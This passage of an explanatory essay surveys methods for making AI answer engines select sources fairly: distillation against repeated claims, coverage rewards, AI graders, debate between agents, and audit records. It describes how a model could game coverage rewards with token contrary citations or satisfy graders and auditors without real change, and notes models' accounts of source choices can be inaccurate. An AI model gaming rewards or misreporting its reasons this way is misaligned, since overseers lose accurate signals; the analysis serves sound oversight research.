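Schuster and colleagues changed the model instead. To counter the effect of repeated claims, they trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer as if it had seen each claim only once. The original model served as the teacher. The method minimizes

loss = 0.2 × (change in answers without repetition) + 0.8 × (gap between answers with repetition and the teacher's answers without it)

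The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second removes the effect of the extra copy. Training used newspapers and named individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts, which were absent from training.

The method worked well when combined with a prompt to consider credibility. When the model compared a claim from a government agency with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Against social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

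Losing more than a quarter of a sensible preference is a real drawback. The method also copies the teacher's preferences whether or not they are sound, so a model that favored one publisher too heavily would still do so. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the result extends to reworded copies.

### Rewards for evidence left out

Reinforcement learning could penalize omissions directly. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) describes search agents that earned half their reward for a correct answer and half for finding the documents needed to reach it. This reward outperformed earlier retrieval rewards on most benchmarks. Adding a penalty for fetching irrelevant documents weakened the incentive to search again, even when the agent was still missing documents it needed. Developers who want thorough searches may therefore have to accept that agents will fetch some irrelevant documents.

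Those questions had known answers and a known list of required documents. For contested questions, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering a list of perspectives:

coverage = perspectives on the list that the answer matches / all perspectives on the list

The first reward matched perspectives one to one, so a single vague sentence couldn't earn credit for several, and a second reward discouraged repetition. On the main test, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.2 before training, when told to give several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without that instruction. The approach could extend to sources by using a list of studies instead of a list of perspectives.

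But rewarding coverage can encourage a model to add citations just to earn the reward. In the ten-study example, suppose training rewards citing at least one study from the other side. A model that had cited three positive studies could earn the reward by adding one negative study. This would lower the reader's estimate only from 0.93 to 0.84, whereas all ten studies together support 0.16. The model could also mention the negative study so briefly that readers may miss it.

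A better reward would depend on what a reader concludes. A second model could read only the finished answer and estimate the probability that the treatment works, and training could penalize the gap between that estimate and the probability the full pool supports. The penalty would be 0.77 for the answer with three positive studies and 0.69 for the answer with the token addition, so the addition would barely reduce it. One sentence giving the count of four out of ten could remove most of the penalty. The mix of studies would still need a check, because a one-sided set can also lead to the right probability. This design is based on the arithmetic, and a model trained on it might find another way to satisfy the grader.

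Outside artificial pools, a reward needs a grader that can detect missing evidence, and current graders are unreliable. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted one fault, such as omitted evidence, in each copy of research agents' work and checked whether AI judges scored the original higher. The best judge succeeded on 47.5% of the reports. Ties counted as failures, so this score doesn't show that the judge was worse than guessing, but the judge is still far too weak to train on with confidence. Grading a report piece by piece raised GPT-5.4's success from 38.0% to 55.3%, and helped particularly with omitted evidence. Judges did worse when they had to pick the version without the fault from several, which is how developers often use them.

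Somebody also has to define the right balance. In a pool of equal studies, the evidence determines the target. Fu and colleagues used a list of perspectives that a machine wrote and people reviewed. OpenAI wrote its own reference answers, and Anthropic used its own model as the main grader. Each choice is understandable, but a reward built this way teaches the model its designer's idea of balance, and the rival standards for choosing sources differ most on the questions readers care about most. A developer could at least publish the target and let critics rerun the training with a different one.

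### A second agent on the other side

A developer could also reward a second agent for finding what the first left out. The idea comes from *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge and rewarding the winner. They expected exposing a misleading argument to be easier than inventing one that withstands the opponent's criticism.

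*AI Safety via Debate* reports a small experiment that resembles source selection. A program acting as judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two opposing debaters chose them. Every pixel was real, so a debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, and the opponent could respond by showing others.

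Experiments with language models have given mixed support for debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, with software checking their quotations. Compared with no debate, this raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. On other tasks, its advantage over a judge working alone was less consistent.

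Readers of an answer engine are in much the same position as those judges, since they rarely open the sources. This makes debate more promising for source selection than for many other uses. But debate would roughly double the amount of searching, and two agents that share an index can't find a trial missing from it.

An agent rewarded for each contrary source will find some on any question, including whether the Earth is flat. Rewarding only sources that bring the judge closer to the right conclusion would prevent this in a fixed pool, where the tester knows that conclusion. On the live web, whether this works depends on the judge, because a good searcher assigned to the wrong side of a settled question could make it look open.

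### User settings and published records

An answer engine could give readers back some of the choice of sources by letting them prefer clinical trials to news reports, or exclude pages from companies selling the product they are asking about. The software that filters search results should apply these settings, because models often fail to follow instructions about which sources to disregard.

Developers can use a fixed pool of sources to test whether a user setting works as it should. If a user prefers medical journals, the setting should change which negative study the engine cites, but the engine should still cite one if those journals contain plenty. The engine could also display what the setting removed, for example twelve of the sixteen studies that found no effect. Readers who want only sources they agree with can ignore that notice, so user control protects people less from their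 own bias than from the company's.

A published record of the queries, the pages the search returned, the pages the model opened and the pages it cited would help outside auditors more than most readers. OpenAI already gives developers a list of the pages consulted. With the fuller record, an auditor could label each page's findings and calculate how much a real answer leans, much as in the laboratory test.

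Few readers would look through 74 pages, since they seldom click on the links they already have. Queries can also reveal personal details, so a company would have to publish a sample with those removed, and marketers would study it for ways to get their own pages cited. Written reasons for each rejected page would add little, because models' accounts of their source preferences don't always match their choices. If auditors rewarded companies for the number of contrary pages opened, agents could learn to open them without otherwise changing their behavior. This kind of record also omits pages that the search never returned. To find those, an auditor would have to run a separate search in another index, which is slow and expensive but feasible for a few hundred important questions.
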